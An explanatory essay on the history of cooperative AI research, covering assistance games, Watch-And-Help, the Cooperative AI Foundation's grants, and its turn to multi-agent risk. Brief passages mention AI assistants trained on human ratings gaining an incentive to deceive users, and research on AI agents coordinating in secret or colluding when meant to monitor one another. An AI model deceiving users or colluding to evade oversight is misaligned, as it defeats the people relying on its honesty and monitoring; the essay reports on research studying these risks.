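Puig and colleagues also gave a competent Bob a random goal. He often undid what Alice had just done, leaving her worse off than if she had worked alone. Their goals conflicted in 40% of all episodes, and in 65% of those that involved putting away groceries or setting the table. Bob was meant to have no interests apart from Alice's, but a wrong belief about her goal was enough to produce a conflict. In trials with 12 participants, people handled this better than the program that played Alice. They noticed that the helper was working against them and did other parts of the chore first, while the program kept returning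 to the disputed part.

### Learning while helping

Bob finishes learning before he starts to help, so he can't correct a wrong guess about the goal. "Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning", by Shah and nine co-authors, argues against separating learning from helping. Its alternative is the assistance game, in which a human and an assistant act in the same environment and share a reward function that only the human knows. The human's actions depend on that function, so the assistant can learn about it by watching or asking while it acts.

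Alan Fern and colleagues had proposed a version of assistance games in 2014, and Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed another in 2016. *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later*, a retrospective by Lawrence Chan, one of Shah's co-authors, describes the plan many researchers had in mind at the time, which was to infer human values from a large database of behaviour and then train an AI to maximise them. Assistance games were a response to some of the problems with that plan.

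Shah explained the argument on TalkRL with a robot that has to bake a pie for Alice. She is at the office, where the robot can't reach her. It doesn't know whether she wants apple, blueberry or cherry, but the crust is the same for all three. Suppose the crust takes an hour, the filling and baking take another, and Alice will be home in an hour. A robot that must learn what she wants before acting waits for her and serves the pie after three hours. A robot that guesses can serve a pie after two hours, but if the three fillings are equally likely, the pie will be wrong two times out of three. The assistant makes the crust, asks Alice about the filling when she arrives, and serves the right pie after two hours.

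The assistant's advantage is that its plan can include a question whose answer it doesn't yet have. Shah and his co-authors also considered a robot that alternates between a learning module and an acting module. Shah said this doesn't work either, because the modules still don't communicate with each other.

Reward learning is a special case of assistance in which all the communication comes before any action. An ideal assistant could therefore do anything an ideal reward learner does, so it should never do worse. It does better whenever it can start useful work before the communication is finished.

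Combining the stages has two other benefits. First, the robot can put off questions that are unlikely to affect what it does. A robot built only to learn θ may ask Alice where she would hide if Martians landed, since her answer is part of her preferences, but an assistant can wait to ask until Martians are on their way. Second, an assistant can learn by watching Alice, without asking. If she starts collecting ingredients for a pie, it can fetch the mixing bowl straight away.

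This analysis concerns ideal agents, and Shah acknowledged that building one would be difficult. The agent would have to keep a probability for every reward function Alice might have and update them all as she acts, which takes far too much computation when there are many possibilities. He had no plans to continue with the mathematics, although he still thought AI systems should reason this way. Deep learning adds another difficulty because developers don't write the reasoning by hand, so the trained model itself would have to remain unsure of what people want.

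### Helpers after 2020

Researchers soon moved Watch-And-Help closer to what Shah recommended. *NOPA* (2023) introduced an online version in which the helper must infer the goal while helping. Puig and colleagues had asked for this after seeing the damage a helper could do with the wrong goal. *GOMA* (2024) let the helper and the person exchange messages, and tested this in 25 simulated scenarios and with 12 human participants. In *Constrained Human-AI Cooperation* (2024), by Peng, Shu and colleagues, the helper must also notice its partner's physical constraints, such as using a wheelchair or being unable to reach high shelves.

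These were all simulations. *Towards Open Complex Human-AI Agents Collaboration Systems for Problem Solving* (2025) uses Watch-And-Help to illustrate how much work remains before such helpers can act in the physical world. *Modeling the Mental World for Embodied AI* (2026), a review, calls the original challenge an important benchmark because it tests understanding through collaboration. That seems right, since a helper could identify the correct goal and still fail to help achieve it.

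The computing problem in assistance games has also become easier. Earlier experiments used small grid worlds with about ten or fewer possible reward settings, and goals such as collecting lemons. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) set up an assistance game in Minecraft with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, too many for any program to list, so the assistant has to approximate. Stuart Russell and Anca Dragan worked on both this paper and the award-winning one.

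Laidlaw and colleagues present assistance games as an alternative to the usual current methods for building AI assistants. A coding tool that completes a programmer's line predicts what the programmer would do next, but it might be more useful if it complemented the programmer's work. They also argue that training on human ratings can give an assistant an incentive to deceive its user, and that assistance games remove this incentive.

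Theory has advanced too. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gave the first provably efficient learning algorithms for assistance games played over many rounds. It measures their performance by "assistance regret", which is how many fewer points the person and the assistant earned than the best joint policy would have earned in hindsight. If the best policy would have earned 80 points over 100 rounds and the pair earned 70, the regret is 10. The paper allows the person's preferences to change between rounds, but it also proves basic limits on learning to assist in what it calls the adaptive setting.

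Some researchers now want assistants that don't need to infer a goal. Shallow Review's list of recent research, *Assistance games, assistive agents*, includes a paper on helping someone without inferring their rewards and another on training language-model agents to empower people.

### Learning from experts who don't teach

In *Emergent Social Learning via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ndousse, Eck and colleagues (2020) studied whether a novice agent can learn from experts that happen to be nearby, pursue their own rewards and gain nothing by teaching. The workshop version was titled "Learning Social Learning".

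Ordinary reinforcement learning is bad at learning by watching an expert. A novice that sees an expert unlock a door but gets no reward itself has nothing to learn from. Ndousse and colleagues also trained the novice to predict what it would see next. To do that well, it has to predict what the expert will do, so it learns from the demonstration even without a reward.

They tested this in a game where agents must visit identical-looking tiles in a hidden order. An agent earns 1 point for its first tile and for each correct move after that, and loses 1.5 for each wrong move. With three tiles, a random guess about the second is right half the time, so it loses a quarter of a point on average. An agent that hasn't learned to use what the guess reveals scores higher by stopping after one tile. Every agent that trained alone ended up doing this, and so did novices that trained beside experts without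 the prediction task.

Most of the five novices with the prediction task outscored the experts. They waited while an expert searched for the order and took the penalties for its mistakes, and then followed it. Ndousse and colleagues call this "a non-cooperative strategy". It doesn't harm the expert in this game, but a group of only such novices would have a mixed-motive problem, because each would do better if another searched first.

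The skill carried over, with no further training, to three environments the novices had never seen: a version with four tiles and two larger ones with walls. The original experts did very badly with four tiles, because they kept making the same mistakes and there are six possible orders instead of two. The novices did better by following new experts who knew the environment. Agents that had learned by imitation did worse than the original experts in all three environments.

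One novice became so dependent on experts after about 500,000 episodes that it began to perform worse when alone. When the researchers switched it to training alone three-quarters of the time, it recovered and outperformed agents that had always trained alone.

However, the experiment made social learning unusually easy. Agents turned from red to blue as they earned points, so novices could see whom to follow. When there was no penalty for wrong guesses, novices didn't learn to rely on experts. When the experts were less skilled, only one novice in five outscored them. A later paper, *On the Role of Emergent Communication for Social Learning* (2023), added messages that the agents learn to send and tested teams whose members differed in skill.

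### The papers about conflict

Judging by their titles, about eleven of the other 22 papers the workshop accepted were about conflicting interests. They covered voting rules, negotiation over who does which task, and the losses a group suffers when everyone acts selfishly. "Multi-Principal Assistance Games", by Arnaud Fickinger and colleagues, studied an assistant that serves several people whose preferences can clash.

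Jonathan Gray and colleagues built a program that reached human-level play in no-press Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for control of Europe. Only one can win outright, but players need one another's support. "No-press" means players can't send messages, so the game tests whether a program can form and break alliances through its moves alone. This version leaves out the talking and promising that "Open Problems in Cooperative AI" treats as central.

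Oesterheld and Conitzer's paper is closer to that agenda. It considers people who each send a representative, such as a program, to play a game for them. The people can sometimes agree on new instructions that are guaranteed to leave each of them at least as well off as before, without having to predict how the representatives will play. This would be useful to companies or states that had AI systems bargaining for them and wanted a breakdown in negotiations to do less harm.

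It is hard to say whether the award committee preferred common-interest work. If about eleven of the 26 papers were on conflicting interests, a random choice of four would include none of them about 9% of the time, so chance could explain why none won. Common-interest research may also be easier to judge. When everyone shares a reward, researchers can compare methods by a single score, but when interests conflict, they also have to decide whose gains count.

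## How the Cooperative AI Foundation grew out of the workshop and the paper

Six of the workshop's nine organisers next made their case to scientists outside AI. Their four-page commentary, "Cooperative AI: machines must learn to find common ground", appeared in *Nature* on 4 May 2021 and announced a new charity with $15 million to spend on the subject. University of Waterloo's *Kate Larson and her colleagues publish commentary in Nature* (2021) lists the authors as Dafoe, Bachrach, Hadfield, Horvitz, Larson and Graepel, who are all on NeurIPS's list of the workshop's organisers.

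In their *Nature* commentary, Dafoe and colleagues added that AI research had long been "steeped in a kind of methodological individualism", meaning that researchers studied each agent as if it were alone in the world. Their example was self-driving cars, which were getting better at handling the physical world but were still poor at coordinating with other cars and pedestrians.

The six authors also believed that cooperative intelligence was unlikely to emerge as a by-product of other AI research. The case for a dedicated fund depends on something like this being true, because $15 million would achieve very little if cooperative skill were going to arrive anyway. By 2025 Dafoe claimed only that dedicated work would bring more cooperative intelligence sooner. This weaker claim is easier to defend, but it makes the foundation's effect harder to measure, since some of the progress would have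 happened without the foundation.

### Did the paper lead to the foundation?

The $15 million came from the Center for Emerging Risk Research, a Swiss nonprofit concerned with the quality of life of future generations. It is now called Macroscopic Ventures, according to EA Forum's *Cooperative AI Foundation* (2025). On its website in 2021, the Cooperative AI Foundation described itself as a "forthcoming" charity and named five prospective trustees: Dafoe, Horvitz, Hadfield and Amodei, who had organised the workshop, and Ruairi Donnelly.

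The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation whose president is Dafoe, states that the paper "resulted in the creation of a $15 million foundation". The order of events fits this, since Dafoe and colleagues put the paper online on 15 December 2020 and the announcement in *Nature* came 140 days later. But that is a short time to agree on $15 million, find five trustees and get a commentary into a leading journal. The talks with the funder may well have begun before the paper came out, when the Center could have seen only drafts and plans. The 2021 announcement does not date them.

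The Center may also have been backing a group of researchers as much as a paper, since Dafoe was the paper's first author, an organiser of the workshop and a prospective trustee. The Center was interested enough in the subject to promise $3 million directly to a laboratory run by Conitzer, another organiser, and it might have funded research on cooperation even without the paper. The paper clearly gave the foundation its agenda and probably helped to secure the money, but "resulted in" is a stronger claim than the evidence supports.

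The charity started slowly. Its founders incorporated it as a company on 30 June 2021, eight weeks after the announcement, according to the Charity Commission's *Governing document COOPERATIVE AI FOUNDATION*. The Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, registered it on 12 December 2022, exactly two years after the workshop. It spent about £92,000 in 2022 and £2.35 million in 2023, according to the Commission's *Financial history COOPERATIVE AI FOUNDATION*.

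### The second workshop

The foundation co-sponsored the second Cooperative AI workshop, held online at NeurIPS on 14 December 2021. None of the original nine organised it. The foundation lists the new organisers as Edward Hughes, Natasha Jaques, Jakob Foerster, Kalesha Bullard and Noam Brown. Dafoe sat on the panel and Hadfield gave the closing remarks.

The new organisers divided the subject in two. One half was about giving AI systems a reason to cooperate when their interests partly conflict. The other was about coordinating when everyone already wants to, for example with a partner the agent has never met. This is roughly the distinction between mixed-motive and common-interest games. The 2020 workshop had awarded no prizes for work on mixed-motive games. Judging by their titles, none of the four best papers of 2021 was about them either. Two were about cooperative settings, one about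 how knowledge builds up across generations, and one about teams that face an adversary.

The invited speakers also came from a narrower range of disciplines in 2021. The 2020 speakers included a political scientist and a legal scholar. In 2021, five of the six worked in computer science, and the sixth, Michael Muthukrishna of the London School of Economics, spoke about cultural evolution.

### How the foundation decides what to fund

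The Cooperative AI Foundation judges research by its importance, neglectedness and tractability, as do a growing number of philanthropic organisations. Research is important to the foundation if it helps make advanced AI systems cooperate for everyone's benefit, so a result that matters a lot within its own discipline may still score low. Research is neglected if nobody else is likely to do it soon. If several groups are already racing to solve the same problem, funding one of them changes little. Tractability is the chance of making progress. The foundation looks for improvements over the next 10 to 20 years or longer.

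Another rule addresses the dual-use problem that Dafoe and colleagues had raised. The foundation wants "differential progress", meaning large gains in skills that raise social welfare in many settings, relative to gains in skills that also serve deception, manipulation or coercion. Suppose one project would improve agents' ability to reach fair deals by 10 points and their ability to make threats by 8, while another would improve them by 6 and 1. A funder who looked only at cooperation would choose the first project, but under differential progress the second looks better, because its gain in reaching fair deals exceeds its gain in making threats by 5 points instead of 2.

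Reviewers of real projects don't have such numbers and have to guess the effects before anyone has done the research. They also can't judge a skill in isolation, because whether it raises welfare depends on who else has it.

Some of the foundation's own grants show how difficult this judgement can be. Its list of grants, updated in December 2024, includes £10,000 for Akbir Khan of University College London to study "opponent shaping", in which an agent chooses its moves to guide what the other players learn (Cooperative AI Foundation, 2024). This can lead a group out of mutual defection, but an agent could presumably also use it to teach others to give in.

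Two later grants address the problem more directly. Sophia Hatz of Uppsala University received 639,830 Swedish kronor to find practical ways to measure the coercive capabilities of AI systems, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation (2025). Without such measurements, judgments about differential progress rest mostly on opinion. Mia Taylor of the Center on Long-Term Risk received £74,344 to study how AI systems develop goals such as spite, and how training could favour cooperative dispositions instead. This research may be safer, because a disposition to cooperate is harder to use against people than a skill is.

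### Where the money went

According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Announcements*, its first major grant was $500,000 for the Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab, which Conitzer leads at Carnegie Mellon University. The lab aims to develop a game theory suited to advanced AI agents. The Center's separate $3 million for the lab was about as much as the foundation's first twelve published grants combined.

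The next grant was $200,000 for a postdoctoral position at Oxford, where Christian Schroeder de Witt joined Foerster's new group on multi-agent learning. The foundation later listed this grant as £166,370.

At least seven of the twelve grants on the December 2024 list went to projects led by people who had organised a workshop, given an invited talk at one or won a prize at one. These grants made up roughly three quarters of the money.

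| Recipients | University | Sum | Connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vincent Conitzer | Carnegie Mellon | $500,000 | Organised the 2020 workshop |
| Jakob Foerster, Christian Schroeder de Witt | Oxford | £166,370 | Foerster organised the 2021 workshop |
| Natasha Jaques, Sergey Levine | Washington, Berkeley | $450,000 | Jaques organised the 2021 workshop |
| Tobias Gerstenberg, Dorsa Sadigh | Stanford | $500,000 | Sadigh spoke in 2021 |
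| Ariel Procaccia | Harvard | $233,264 | Spoke in 2021 |
| Matthias Gerstgrasser, David Parkes | Harvard | $140,000 | Parkes co-wrote a winning paper in 2020 |
| Max Kleiman-Weiner | Washington | $293,574 | Co-wrote the same winning paper as Parkes |

Conitzer, Foerster and Jaques are now also advisers to the foundation. None of the listed recipients is a trustee. According to the foundation's *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 December 2024* (2025), a committee that includes outside advisers recommends which applications to approve, the trustees decide on grants above £50,000, and the foundation had no transactions with related parties in 2024.

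In a small field, the best applicants will often be people who have already spoken at its workshops, so the overlap between speakers and grant recipients isn't evidence of favouritism. But it makes the grants weak evidence that the idea spread beyond the group that started it.

The foundation reached more people through contests. It gave $134,175 to Dylan Hadfield-Menell at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for a contest at NeurIPS 2023. The contest was based on Melting Pot, a set of test environments for reinforcement learning agents. The agents had to interact with unfamiliar partners in mixed-motive situations that called for bargaining, enforcement and commitment. The contest drew 672 submissions from 117 teams, who competed for $10,000 in prizes.

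A year later the foundation ran the Concordia Contest, this time for agents built on language models. The agents acted in text worlds that resemble tabletop role-playing games. The contest drew 878 submissions from 197 participants, but only 15 beat the strongest agent supplied for comparison. By 2024 the foundation was moving to language models, as Rohin Shah had suggested in his response to the *Nature* commentary.

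### Money, applicants and fellows

Macroscopic Ventures pays the foundation in instalments. The accounts for 2024 show $3.0 million from a four-year commitment of $11.4 million, presumably part of the original $15 million. From 2022 to 2024 the foundation took in about £6.8 million and spent £4.2 million. At the end of 2024 it held £2.7 million, about eighteen times the £150,000 its reserves policy requires.

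Yet the foundation had funded only three of the roughly 350 applications it received that year, for a total of £657,000, with two more awaiting revisions. It had plenty of money in the bank, so it probably funded so few because it liked few of the proposals. It responded by describing more precisely what it wanted and asking only the best applicants for a full proposal.

The Cooperative AI Foundation also began to fund doctoral students, who might write better proposals later. The first round of its PhD fellowship produced 16 fellows, eight with full funding and eight with other benefits. The foundation chose 14 fellows for 2026 from 240 applications, according to its *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows*. One fellow will look for the circuits inside AI models that let agents coordinate in secret. Another will build a test environment with decoy agents that try to draw others into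 collusion. Both projects relate to the worry that AI systems meant to watch one another might collude.

The Cooperative AI Foundation has since reduced its support for PhD students. In the 2026 round, it offered top candidates up to $40,000 a year for living costs. The *Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship 2027* does not cover tuition or living costs. It offers $7,000 a year for conferences and computing, $600 for wellbeing and productivity, and small equipment grants.

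The 2027 rules also show how far the foundation's priorities have moved from the prizes of 2020. The foundation considers cooperation failures between agents with different objectives the most important, so it scores research in which everyone shares a goal low on impact. It generally won't consider work on aligning one AI agent with one person. A student who proposed the research in *Watch-And-Help*, "Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning" or *Too many cooks* would probably struggle to get a fellowship today.

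### Who runs it

Five of the nine people who organised the first workshop have served as trustees: Dafoe, Hadfield, Horvitz, Amodei and, since October 2025, Graepel. Two others, Conitzer and Larson, are advisers, and the remaining two, Bachrach and Kraus, have no listed role. The other five advisers are Hughes and Joel Leibo, who co-wrote the 2020 paper, and Brown, Foerster and Jaques, who organised the 2021 workshop with Hughes.

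The board changed substantially in 2025. Amodei resigned in March and Donnelly in June, and Hadfield replaced Dafoe as chair in May. Besides Graepel, the new trustees are Audrey Tang, who was Taiwan's first digital minister, and Jesse Clifton, now a grantmaking officer at Macroscopic Ventures, the foundation's main funder. The foundation's website still lists Horvitz, but the copy of the charity register in OpenCharities' *Cooperative Ai Foundation* does not.

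### From cooperation to multi-agent risk

In February 2025 the foundation published *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, by its research director, Lewis Hammond, and colleagues. They argue that groups of interacting AI agents can fail in ways that a single agent can't, so testing each system separately is not enough. They discuss collusion, conflict, unstable dynamics, security weaknesses that appear only when agents interact, and "emergent agency", in which a group comes to act like an agent with goals of its own.

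The 2020 paper was mostly about how AI could help people and machines cooperate, and discussed such dangers in one section near the end. The 2025 report focuses on them, which made the subject easier to present to regulators, whose job is to prevent harm. Before the report was finished, the foundation took a short version to the consultation on the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The foundation says later drafts of the code included most of its suggested additions on multi-agent risks.

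The report also helped to inspire the largest funding round connected with the field so far. On 11 June 2026 the foundation and its partners invited proposals for up to $10 million of research on the safety of interacting agents, as Google DeepMind announced in *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026). The other partners are Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation that manages the call, and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder. Google.org, Google's charitable arm, supports the call. Projects can receive up to $1 million each, twice the foundation's largest earlier published grant, and the partners planned to name the recipients in autumn 2026.

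The call has four priorities: realistic test environments, such as virtual marketplaces; the study of how networks of agents behave and become unstable; tests of the systems that agents use to establish identity, reputation and commitments; and ways of monitoring large numbers of agents already in use. Commitment was one of the four capabilities in the 2020 paper, but the paper otherwise influenced the call only indirectly. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety* credits three recent works, including the 2025 report, as the call's inspiration, and lists the 2020 paper among more than a dozen earlier works on which those three build.

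The case for funding this work has changed too. The 2021 *Nature* article expressed doubt that other AI research would produce cooperative intelligence at all. The partners in the 2026 call expect market forces to solve some of the problems and want to pay for work on those that "fall through the gaps". The gaps are most likely to be between companies. A company loses money when its own agents work badly together, so it has a strong incentive to fix them, but when agents from several companies interact badly, each company can leave the problem to the others.
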